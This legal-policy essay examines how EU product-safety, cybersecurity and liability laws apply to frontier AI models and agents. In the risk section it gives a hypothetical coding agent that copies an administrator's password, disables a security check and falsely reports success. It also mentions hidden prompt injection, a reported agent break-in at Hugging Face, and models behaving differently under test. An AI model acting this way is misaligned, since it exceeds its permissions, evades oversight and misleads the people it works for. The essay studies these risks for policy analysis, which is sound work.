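# Applying general product-safety and cybersecurity law to frontier AI risks

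## What do these laws regulate, and what can go wrong with frontier AI?

Product law governs what a business may sell, how safe its goods must be and who pays when they hurt somebody. Some product laws cover a single sector, such as medical devices or cars. Others, called horizontal laws, apply across many kinds of product or business. The European Union (EU) has several horizontal laws, covering product safety, the cybersecurity of products and liability for defects. The newer ones treat software as a product, so they already cover much software, including some artificial intelligence (AI).

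Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems built on them. Many of the worries about it, such as hackers, bugs and criminal users, are familiar from other software. A less familiar one is misalignment, in which an AI system acts on aims or strategies that its developer or user did not intend, even without an attacker. In the worst case, misalignment could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts loss of control among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That duty comes from the AI Act, which legislators wrote for AI. They wrote the horizontal product-safety and cybersecurity laws mostly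 for unsafe consumer goods and insecure connected devices, and it is much less clear how far those laws can govern misalignment.

### From risk assessment to lawsuit

The European model of product law goes back to 1985. Before then, according to *Understanding the Regulatory Approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* (Chiara, 2025), national authorities wrote highly prescriptive technical rules and sometimes issued certificates themselves. Since then, legislators have written only essential requirements, the broad safety or security goals that a product must meet, and left the detail to technical standards. In 2008, a reform called the New Legislative Framework added common procedures for assessing, marking and policing products.

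Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the manufacturer of a smart door lock, for example, first assesses the lock's cybersecurity risks. The assessment considers the lock's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use, the conditions of use, and how long it is likely to stay in service. The manufacturer then has to design the lock to meet the Act's essential requirements. The same requirements apply to every product within the Act's scope, however small the risk, but riskier products face a stricter check.

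Next the manufacturer has to show that the lock complies. The easiest way is to follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, authorities must presume that a product following it meets the matching requirement. The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't use it must prove compliance some other way. The manufacturer may assess most products itself, but the recitals of the Act's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), list smart locks among the consumer products that need a stricter procedure. Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration and attaches the CE marking. The European Commission's *The Blue Guide* (2024) describes the marking as the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the essential requirements, though buyers often mistake it for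 official approval.

The lock can now go on sale. Most product duties start when a product is placed on the market, which means its first supply in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. This starting point is awkward for frontier AI, because it can be hard to say when a model has become a product at all, and a developer may use its own model inside the company for months before releasing it (internal deployment).

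After the sale, the lock's manufacturer must keep fixing vulnerabilities for a support period, whose length it sets using criteria in the Act. It must also report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. Chiara points out that covering a product's whole life is not typical of EU product-safety law, which concentrates on the period before sale. A market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products on the market, can order a fix, a withdrawal (which stops further supply) or a recall (which brings back what customers already have). If the lock fails and someone is injured, the victim can sue for compensation, which is the only one of these steps that a private person starts.

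### Five laws and their dates

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", its term for software or hardware with a data connection, including the remote processing the product depends on. It aims to reduce the widespread vulnerabilities and missing security updates that have long been problems in connected products. Manufacturers have the heaviest duties, while distributors mainly have to check that the CE marking and paperwork are in order.

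The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies to items that consumers use or are likely to use, but only to risks that no more specific EU law covers. Its central rule is that businesses may supply "only safe products". Manufacturers must carry out an internal risk analysis and keep the technical file for ten years. The Regulation lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things that bear on safety, so its drafters plainly had some form of machine learning in mind. Authorities may act against a product that turns out to be dangerous even if it follows a standard.

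Most EU product laws rely for enforcement on the Market Surveillance Regulation, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Other laws set the requirements, and this regulation adds product checks, border controls, corrective action and penalties. The European Commission's *EU product rules* (2021) counted 73 pieces of legislation that the regulation covered.

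The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), governs compensation and explicitly names software as a product. It makes manufacturers, and in some cases importers and others in the supply chain, pay for damage that a defect causes to people, their private property or their private data. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

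The AI Act uses the tools of product law (standards, conformity assessment, the CE marking) and also protects fundamental rights. One set of its rules covers AI systems, especially those it classes as high-risk, such as some used in recruitment. Another covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The most capable of these are classed as models with "systemic risk". This class includes models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations and any others that the Commission designates. The AI Office, a Commission department, enforces the Act against providers of general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other systems. According to the consolidated text in EdLaw's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the Act does not affect other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety.

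| Law | Whom it mainly binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Market Surveillance Regulation | National authorities and the businesses they supervise | 16 July 2021 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Businesses supplying consumer products | 13 December 2024 |
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; providers and users of AI systems | Duties for general-purpose models: 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. High-risk systems: 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside regulated products |
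| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers; to a lesser degree importers and distributors | Reporting duties: 11 September 2026. Main product duties: 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers; importers and others in some cases | Products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 |

In early December 2026, only the two oldest laws apply in full. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act are still a year away, under its *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates for the high-risk rules, which the EU postponed in July 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites late technical standards as one reason compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. This is a weakness of the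 regulatory model itself, because when essential requirements are broad and the standards are missing, a manufacturer knows the goal but has little guidance on how to show that it has met it.

### Models, systems and agents

What a company has supplied determines which duties apply and to whom. An AI model is a component, the trained core of an AI system. According to Recital 97 of the AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. An AI agent is a system that plans a series of actions and carries them out using tools, with little human involvement. For example, it might search a database, send an email and then issue a refund.

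The AI Act has no legal category for agents. The European Commission thinks it doesn't need one, because the Act's definitions of system and model together cover them. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They point out that if a software firm builds a recruitment agent on a model licensed from a frontier developer, the law treats the model and the agent separately. The developer is responsible for the model under the rules for general-purpose models, while the software firm is responsible for the agent, which is a high-risk system because it screens and ranks job applicants.

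Companies can exploit this division. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recalls the dispute over Clearview AI, an American company whose facial-recognition system drew on as many as three billion images. When regulators argued that the system violated privacy, Clearview replied that its algorithm was only a neutral model, separate from its database of face data. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, mostly because of differences in privacy law. Other companies could easily reuse its argument. After an accident involving an AI agent, the model's developer can blame the tools and permissions that the software firm added, and the firm can blame the model.

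### Four kinds of risk

Attackers can exploit flaws in software. Log4Shell was a flaw in a widely used logging component that let outsiders run their own code on other people's machines. Chiara mentions it among the attacks that persuaded lawmakers to regulate open-source software. AI agents have related flaws. An outsider may hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads the text may carry them out.

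In an ordinary malfunction, an AI agent fails at its task without any outside interference. For example, one of the agents that Nannini and colleagues list reads invoices, checks them against purchase orders and triggers payment. Such an agent could misread a decimal point and pay a supplier ten times too much.

A user can cause harm by deliberately misusing an AI system that works properly. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X and its AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexual images, some possibly of children, appeared on the network. Help Net Security reported that the Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate such material. The ban covers tools made for other uses if the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the tools lack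 adequate safeguards.

In a hypothetical case of misalignment, a user asks an agent that writes, tests and deploys code to get a broken service running by morning. A security check blocks the repair, so the agent copies an administrator's password from a file, switches off the check and reports success. No one attacked the agent, its user did not want it to do this, and every step worked. In a real incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

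Not every specialist would put misalignment on the list. In a footnote, Nannini and colleagues assign systems that change their own goals without outside control to "the domain of science fiction". But they also treat it as a real compliance problem that reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, may lead an agent to evade human oversight. These positions are compatible, because an agent can cause harm by evading oversight without changing its goals. The coding agent kept its goal but reached it by means that nobody had approved, which is enough to count as misalignment in the sense used here.

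### Why misalignment strains product law

The absence of an attacker matters most for cybersecurity law. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", and its definitions of narrower terms refer to an adversary or a malicious actor. It is at least doubtful that the password-copying agent's dangerous disposition is a vulnerability. However, the Act's definition of cybersecurity risk refers only to loss or disruption from an incident, and Chiara reads it as wide enough to cover unintentional events.

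All of the safety laws have a manufacturer assess risk in light of the product's purpose, which is difficult for a general-purpose AI model. By legal definition, such a model can perform many distinct tasks, and its provider cannot list them all. Considering "reasonably foreseeable use" widens the assessment somewhat, but the phrase fits human behaviour better than a plan that an AI agent devises by itself. Providers also have an incentive to describe their products modestly. Under the July 2026 amendments, whether an AI system counts as a safety component, and so may be high-risk, depends on the purpose its provider declares, and the recitals exclude systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience.

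Product law also assumes that the product tested behaves like the product sold. With AI, this assumption can fail in two ways. First, an agent may change after release as it accumulates memory and feedback. The General Product Safety Regulation and the Product Liability Directive both make a product's ability to learn a factor to consider. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. Second, a model that has not changed may still behave differently in a test because something in the test reveals that it is a test. Clauses about learning do not obviously help with this, and a manufacturer could have clean test results and believe them in good faith.

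An AI product may harm people who never bought or used it. The General Product Safety Regulation defines safety in terms of consumers' health and safety, so it is poorly suited to an agent that damages a stranger's computer network. The Product Liability Directive is broader, allowing any natural person who suffers the listed kinds of damage to claim, even if they were not a customer. Companies cannot claim, and the directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. If the coding agent wrecked another firm's servers, that firm would have to claim under other law.

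For each of the five laws, we therefore need to ask which of these risks it covers (exploited flaws, malfunction, misuse or misalignment) and at what stage. The stage can matter as much as the risk. A duty that begins when a product is placed on the market does not cover an agent that causes damage while its developer is still using it in-house, and a right to compensation arises only after someone has been harmed.

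## When does a frontier model count as a product?

A developer can offer the same model through a website, in a phone app or as a file to download, but the model's legal position depends on how it is offered. Each of the five laws except the Market Surveillance Regulation has its own test for what it covers.

### Four tests of scope

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) lists three conditions for the Act to apply. There must be a product with digital elements, someone must make it available on the EU market, and its intended or reasonably foreseeable use must include a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Almost any AI software meets the last condition. Even an offline text editor meets it, because the operating system it runs on can connect to other devices or networks.

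The first condition, that the model be a "product with digital elements", is the difficult one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines such a product as software or hardware together with its "remote data processing solutions", including components placed on the market separately. It defines software as the part of an electronic information system that "consists of computer code". Remote data processing is processing at a distance that uses software designed by or for the manufacturer, and the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it. These definitions do not exclude AI, and the Act has an article on products that are also high-risk AI systems.

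On 27 July 2026 the European Commission approved guidance, C(2026) 5252, on how it reads these terms. Software counts if the user obtains it and runs it on their own side. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes a passage under which software that runs remotely and that the user merely accesses "is not, on that basis alone, a product with digital elements". Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, gives the example that an app installed on a phone is a product, while a web application that works only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product. The March 2026 draft, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), still treated remote access, like a download, as a way of making software available.

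The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Formal adoption must wait for translations into all EU languages, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. Even so, Lewis Silkin expects market surveillance authorities to be guided by it.

Cloud services are still subject to some regulation. Recital 12 in the European Union's official text refers to the NIS 2 Directive, which applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers. That directive covers how an organisation manages its own security risks but does not set conditions for selling a product.

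The recitals of the Product Liability Directive treat software as a product whether it is stored on a device, accessed through the cloud or supplied as a service. They also treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Pure information, such as the content of an e-book or source code alone, is not a product. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

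The General Product Safety Regulation applies to any consumer "item", including one supplied free or as part of a service. It does not define "item", and its definition of a product does not mention software, so lawyers can dispute whether it covers an app supplied without hardware. On a narrow reading, the Regulation's references to cybersecurity features and learning functions concern software inside physical goods, such as a talking toy, but a broader reading allows an item to be intangible.

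Article 11 of the Cyber Resilience Act gives the broad reading some support. It keeps parts of the General Product Safety Regulation in force for products with digital elements when those products pose risks that the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover. These products include standalone software, so the drafters may have assumed that the older law covered it too. But Article 11 would still make sense if it had an effect only for hardware, so it does not settle the dispute.

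The AI Act applies different tests to models and systems. A developer takes on the duties for general-purpose models when it places such a model on the EU market. Recital 97 lists programming interfaces, software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of doing so. The rules for AI systems apply when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, which can include the provider's own use of the system.

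### One model, six kinds of supply

Suppose that in 2028, when all four laws apply, a developer uses one frontier model in six ways. The model is above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

| How people use the model | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | General Product Safety Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website chatbot | No. Users only access it remotely. | Yes. The method of supply is irrelevant. | Unsettled. Consumers use it, but it may not be an "item". | Yes, as a model and as a system. |
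| Phone app | Yes for the app. Unsettled for the model in the cloud, though the text favours inclusion. | Yes, including the cloud software. | Unsettled, because it is standalone software. | Yes, as a model and as a system. |
| Coding agent installed on the user's machine | Yes for the installed program. Unsettled for a model in the cloud. | Yes, including the cloud software. | Unsettled. It also depends on whether consumers are likely to use it. | Yes, as a model and as a system. |
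| Interface built into another firm's product | No for the interface. The other firm must manage its risks as it would a component's. | Yes. Both firms can be manufacturers. | Yes if the other firm sells a consumer device. Unsettled if it sells only software. | Yes. The developer answers for the model, the other firm for the system. |
| Downloadable weights | Unsettled. Weights may not be "software", and an open-source exception may apply. | Unsettled, for similar reasons. | Doubtful. Few consumers use raw weights. | Yes, as a model. Open-source relief does not cover systemic-risk duties. |
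| Research model used only inside the company | No. The company supplies nothing. | Unsettled. Possible if the company first uses it commercially in the EU. | No. The company supplies nothing. | Mostly no. Unsettled if the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights. |

The AI Act covers the first five kinds of supply because its drafters had such models in mind. The Cyber Resilience Act has the most detailed technical duties for software, but its coverage is the most uneven.

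### Is a model in the cloud part of the app?

A frontier model is usually too large to run on a phone, so the app sends the user's question to a data centre, where the model produces the answer. If the model does not count as "remote data processing", the Cyber Resilience Act covers little more than the app's text box and the code that sends messages back and forth.

The Act's text supports including the model. Recital 11 gives the example of a mobile app that needs a programming interface or database provided through a service the manufacturer developed, and it places that service within the Act's scope. The stated aim is for manufacturers to secure the whole product, whether they process data on the user's device or remotely. A chatbot app also appears to pass the European Commission's three-part test, because the processing happens remotely, the app cannot answer questions without it,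 and the developer designed the software. The Commission's draft adds that it does not matter who operates the servers, though the server hardware is not part of the product.

The draft gives the example of a banking app that sends a transfer request to the bank's programming interface, which passes it to a ledger that records the transaction. The Commission includes the interface but excludes the ledger, reasoning that the ledger does not interact directly with the app or support one of its functions. A developer might argue that its model should be excluded too, because it also sits behind an interface. The comparison seems weak to me because the model performs the chatbot app's main function, answering questions. But a bank transfer is not much use without a ledger, so the example leaves some room for argument.

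A harder objection is that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, do not fit the draft's explanation of computer code. The draft explains code as instructions written either in binary form for a processor or in a programming language, and weights are neither. The program that runs the model is certainly code, so the processing as a whole probably still qualifies. But a court could include that program and exclude the weights, which is where misalignment would be.

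The Commission has left the relationship between the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act to possible later guidance, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Until a court or the Commission decides otherwise, a careful manufacturer would treat its own cloud model as part of its app.

Under this rule, if two people send questions to the same model on the same server, one through the app and the other through a browser, the Act's product duties would cover only the use through the app. In practice the developer would probably secure the model for both. But a developer could also replace its app with a progressive web app, a website that behaves much like an installed app. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance excludes these from the Act, along with ordinary websites, unless they support another product's functions. The Act does cover browser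 extensions, because the user installs them.

### Downloadable weights and the open-source exceptions

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets anyone run the model on their own hardware. Weights alone may not be software, but developers usually publish them with code for running the model, and the package looks much more like a software component. The next question is whether the release is commercial.

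The Cyber Resilience Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets everyone freely access, use, modify and redistribute it. Many downloadable models do not fit this definition well. It is unclear what counts as a model's "source code", and developers often withhold their training code and data. A licence that forbids certain uses, or requires very large companies to ask for permission, does not grant all the necessary rights. A release that does not meet the definition falls under the ordinary rule, which covers even free supply if it is part of a commercial activity.

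If a model qualifies as open source, the Act treats its developer as a manufacturer only if the developer makes money from it. The clearest case is charging a price. Using the software as a platform for selling other services also counts, as does requiring personal data for reasons other than security, compatibility or interoperability. How the developer financed the work doesn't matter. According to Orrick, the mere option to buy support or consultancy separately doesn't matter either.

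Many developers give away a model's weights and sell access to the same model on their own servers. Releasing the weights is arguably commercial because it promotes the paid service. However, Orrick also reports that a company offering free and paid versions of open-source software has only the duties of an "open-source software steward" for the free one. Stewards are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, and they face a lighter regime without the CE marking. If the Commission applied this to models, the developer would be a steward for the weights, and the paid version would not be a product because users only access it remotely.

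Under Recital 20, a website that only hosts other people's models does not make them available on the market. But a company that builds an open-source model into its own commercial product must exercise due diligence over that model. Similarly, under the Product Liability Directive, the company can be liable for a defect in the model, but the original developer is not liable if they supplied it outside a commercial activity.

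The AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. It is therefore the only one of the four laws that clearly applies to frontier weights.

### When another firm builds the product

Suppose a travel company adds the developer's model to its booking app through an API. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a firm that builds a new product from bought-in components is the manufacturer of the whole product. The travel company is therefore responsible for the app as its manufacturer.

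The model is probably not the travel company's remote data processing, because the company neither designed it nor had it designed. Under the Commission's draft, a manufacturer has outsourced the design of software only if the supplier builds it solely for the manufacturer, to the manufacturer's specifications, and the manufacturer owns it. Licensing an existing service, even a slightly modified one, does not qualify. The travel company must instead treat the model much like a third-party component, by assessing the risks of relying on it, building safeguards into the app and checking the supplier's security.

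The draft gives a similar example, a banking app with a customer-support chat that another company developed and runs. The bank should isolate the chat from its core banking features, control the flow of data and validate the content. The same precautions make sense for an AI model. The model's developer has no duties under the Act for the interface itself, but it may have some for any software it gives the travel company to install. Most of the burden therefore falls on the travel company, which knows less about the model than the developer does and cannot change it. The draft suggests that manufacturers negotiate security guarantees in their contracts, but a small travel company may struggle to get these from a frontier developer.

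The other laws divide responsibility more evenly. The AI Act splits it between the model's provider and the system's provider, as with the recruitment agent. The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim against both the manufacturer of the finished product and the manufacturer of a defective component.

### Fine-tuning and updates

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples. If the travel company downloads a model's weights, fine-tunes them and ships the result in its own app, it is the manufacturer of that app, including the altered model. If it fine-tunes the model through the developer's hosted service, the result may be only a "slightly modified" version of a licensed service, and would then be treated as a third-party component.

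Under the AI Act, a firm that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become a provider of the modified model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold for this at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Computing power is a poor measure of safety, because a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour.

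All four laws also treat a large enough change, in some form, as creating a new product. The Cyber Resilience Act calls this a "substantial modification", a change after the product reaches the market that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The manufacturer must then assess conformity again, at least for the parts affected. If someone else makes the change and supplies the result, that person may become subject to the manufacturer's duties.

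Under the final guidance, whether a software update is substantial depends on its effect on security risk, not on the size of the change. An update may be substantial if it introduces new routes of attack, makes new attack scenarios possible or changes the likely impact of known ones. A security patch is usually not substantial, even if it involves major technical work. Addleshaw Goddard mentions one exception, a patch that adds externally reachable interfaces in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment.

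Letting a chatbot read email and run code would probably be a substantial modification, unless the developer had foreseen it. Replacing its model with a more capable one is harder to classify. The new model might have the same features but be more inclined to get around a blocked step by unapproved means. This may not help an attacker, so the change could pass as a routine update even though it matters a great deal for misalignment. Manufacturers also have some control over whether an upgrade counts as a substantial modification, since they can anticipate many later upgrades in a broad initial risk assessment.

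According to the draft, a major change to a third party's cloud service should not count as a substantial modification of the product that relies on it. The model's developer could therefore replace the model overnight, and the travel company's booking app would legally remain the same product. The travel company might have to revise its risk assessment, but the draft only encourages the company to make sure that suppliers tell it about changes.

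Updates also affect how long older software stays outside the Act's main product duties. These duties apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. For downloaded software, the relevant date is the first release of a version, and minor updates do not reset it. In the draft's example, a company releases version 1.0.0 on 1 January and version 1.0.1 two weeks later. A customer who buys version 1.0.1 at the end of the month still has a product dating from 1 January. An AI app released shortly before 11 December 2027 could therefore stay outside the main duties at first, but frequent new features would probably bring it under them before long.

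The Product Liability Directive's recitals go further in stating that an AI system's continuous learning can itself be a substantial modification. Nannini and colleagues argue that, for high-risk systems under the AI Act, adaptation that the provider anticipated is particularly hard to distinguish from substantial modification when the system is an agent.

### Models that never leave the company

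A company that uses a model only internally has not placed a product on the market. The Cyber Resilience Act covers only products that a business supplies "for distribution or use" in the EU, and internal use involves no supply. The European Commission's FAQs confirm that the Act does not cover products made for a manufacturer's own use. They note that some other EU product laws do cover such products, so the limit is a legislative choice. The General Product Safety Regulation also applies only when a product is supplied.

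The FAQs' example of development tools is close to the frontier case. Tools that a manufacturer makes for its own use are out of scope unless it markets them separately. Under the guidance, remote data processing also excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, such as the pipeline it uses to build and test software. A developer could therefore use an unreleased agent to write and deploy its phone app's code, and the Act would cover the app but not the agent.

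Test releases fall between internal use and sale. The Act allows developers to supply unfinished software that does not comply, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible warning. Under the recitals, developers should assess the risks before release and meet the security requirements as far as possible. A "preview" that stays open to paying customers for a year would be hard to defend as a test release.

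The Product Liability Directive partly fills the gap because it also applies when a company puts a product into service, meaning the product is first used in the EU in the course of a commercial activity without an earlier sale. Its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. If a developer used an unreleased agent for commercial work in its Paris office and the agent destroyed a stranger's private data, the directive might apply. No court has yet had the chance to rule on this, and a purely experimental run may not count as commercial activity.

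Under the AI Act, the duties for general-purpose models apply only if a provider places the model on the market. The Act's definition of these models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The rules for AI systems can also apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use in the EU. However, the heaviest rules cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, and an internal coding agent would not normally count as high-risk.

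Recital 97 of the EU AI Act makes it less clear whether a model used only internally is covered. It would exempt a developer from the Act's duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties could apply to some internal uses, perhaps including an agent that handles customer complaints. But a recital cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain, and under the articles the duties apply only if the model is placed on the market.

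Developers may also invoke two exclusions. The first, Article 2(6), covers systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". A general-purpose model does not qualify just because someone uses it for research. Few frontier models would qualify, because their developers also build them to sell or to use in ordinary business.

Article 2(8) is more useful to a commercial developer because it does not require a scientific purpose. It excludes research, testing and development activity before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer may struggle to rely on it when an agent's test environment is connected to the internet. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised this issue in practice. The exclusion is also hard to invoke once a company's engineers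 rely on an agent for their daily work.

Even if an internal model lost both exclusions, the duties for general-purpose models would not apply to it, since those still depend on placing it on the market. One duty under the AI Act can arise before a model is on sale, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the systemic-risk computing threshold, or of learning that it will. It is doubtful that even this duty applies to a model its developer never intends to supply in the EU.

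## Do the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements cover a model that misbehaves without an attacker?

The requirements cover part of this problem. When the Cyber Resilience Act applies to a model, for instance as the cloud component of a phone app, the manufacturer must limit what the model can access and damage. Several of these limits apply whether or not anyone is attacking. The Act does much less to address the tendencies behind the misbehaviour, such as a tendency to get around blocked steps or to act differently during a test. No article states this distinction. It follows from how a few definitions fit together, and no court has interpreted them yet.

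### The manufacturer's duties in order

Under Article 13 of the European Union's Act, a manufacturer must first assess its product's cybersecurity risks, considering conditions of use such as the operating environment and the assets that need protection. For a coding agent, those assets would presumably include the user's code, servers and passwords. The manufacturer must use the results at every phase from planning to maintenance to prevent incidents and limit their effects, including effects on users' health and safety. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which the Act defines to include use likely to result from "technical operations or interactions" as well as from human behaviour. A manufacturer that has seen its agent work around blocked steps in the laboratory would struggle to argue that the same behaviour was unforeseeable in a customer's network.

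Part I of Annex I, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, covers the properties of the product itself. It opens with a general duty to ensure "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". It then lists thirteen specific requirements, which apply where the risk assessment makes them relevant. The product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. It must prevent unauthorised access, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, give attackers few openings and log relevant internal activity. To protect outsiders, it must also minimise its own negative impact on the availability of services that other devices or networks provide.

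A manufacturer that considers one of the thirteen requirements inapplicable must justify this in its technical file. Under Recital 55 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the manufacturer should deal with any related risk that remains in some other way, for example by restricting the product to trusted environments or warning users.

Part II of the annex covers vulnerability handling. The manufacturer must list the product's components, test its security regularly, fix vulnerabilities "without delay", publish information about what it has fixed and give outsiders a way to report flaws. Where technically feasible, it must supply security updates separately from new features. This separation is harder for a model than for a software library, because retraining a model to remove one weakness can alter its other behaviour.

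These duties extend to third-party components, and an AI model can be a dangerous one. The law firm CMS reports that security researchers found that about 100 models on a large public repository ran malicious code when loaded.

The support period lasts at least five years, which is a long time in frontier AI, unless people will use the product for less time. However, a manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions needs to fix only the latest one if users can move to it for free and without paying to adapt their hardware or software. The developer can usually arrange this for a model in the cloud, but it is harder with downloaded weights if the new model needs more powerful hardware.

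Finally, the manufacturer assesses whether the product complies. Stricter procedures apply to a list of "important" products, including browsers, password managers, operating systems and general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes. The list does not include chatbots, coding agents or AI models. Classification depends on a product's core function, so a coding agent would not become an important product just because it has a built-in password manager. Most frontier developers could therefore declare their agents compliant on their own responsibility. A manufacturer that later has reason to believe its product does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it.

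### Does a cyber threat need an attacker?

Many of these duties depend on five defined terms, and only some of the definitions mention an attacker.

| Term | Core of the definition | Attacker needed? | Where the term matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threat | "Any potential circumstance, event or action" that could harm information systems, their users or other people | No | The definition of a vulnerability |
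| Vulnerability | A "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit | Open to argument | Finding and fixing flaws |
| Exploitable vulnerability | A vulnerability that an adversary could effectively use in practice | Yes | The condition for sale |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | A vulnerability that, on reliable evidence, a malicious actor has exploited without the system owner's permission | Yes | Reporting |
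| Cybersecurity risk | The potential for loss or disruption from an incident | No | The risk assessment and the general security duty |

The definition of a cyber threat comes from the EU's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), a law on security certification and on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) argue in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that this definition covers unintentional causes as well as deliberate ones. They point to the law's objectives for certification schemes, which include protecting data against "accidental or unauthorised" access and destruction. Another objective is that authorised "persons, programs or machines" can access only what their rights allow.

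If an AI agent deletes a customer's database, that action damages an information system, so the agent's own action is a cyber threat on the plain wording of the definition. This reading goes further than Nolte and colleagues, who discuss the definition in general but not a model's own unwanted actions.

Other parts of the Cyber Resilience Act support this broad reading. The Act defines cybersecurity risk in terms of an "incident", a term from the NIS 2 Directive. An incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, according to the definition reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Incident*. This definition doesn't mention an attacker, which fits Chiara's view that the Act's concept of risk includes unintentional events. The drafters did write "adversary" and "malicious actor" into the narrower definitions,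 so they could require an attacker when they wanted to. A manufacturer reporting a severe incident must also state whether it suspects "unlawful or malicious acts", which would be unnecessary if every incident involved them.

The case for a narrow reading relies more on the Act's purpose. Recital 9 describes products as a route by which "malicious actors" get into larger systems. Under Recital 50, the Act addresses cybersecurity risks "in a targeted manner" and leaves other safety risks to other laws, with the General Product Safety Regulation as the fallback. Recital 51 refers to "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how a high-risk AI system behaves. Much of Annex I's vocabulary, such as "attack surfaces" and "exploitation mitigation", also implies a hostile outsider.

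The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly presents the AI Act as the framework for risks from AI systems and models, and the Cyber Resilience Act as the law on security by design and vulnerability management. This is a policy description, not a legal interpretation, but nothing in the plan suggests that the Commission sees the Cyber Resilience Act as a law on misalignment.

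The definition of a vulnerability suggests a position in between. It involves a weakness and a threat that can exploit it. If the model's bad tendency were the weakness and its own action were the threat, the model would be exploiting itself, which strains the meaning of the word. The definition works much better if the agent's action is the threat and the vulnerability is a missing control elsewhere, such as one that would stop the agent from reading a password file, using an overly broad access token or switching off a security check.

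On this interpretation, the Act covers the controls around a misbehaving model, even when there is no attacker, but not the model's tendency to misbehave. This interpretation is also consistent with Recital 50, because a failure of access control is a cybersecurity matter whatever caused it. Neither a court nor the Commission has adopted it, and a manufacturer could contest it. The definition of a cyber threat may also change, because the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes to repeal the 2019 law that contains it.

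### Four cases, from easy to hard

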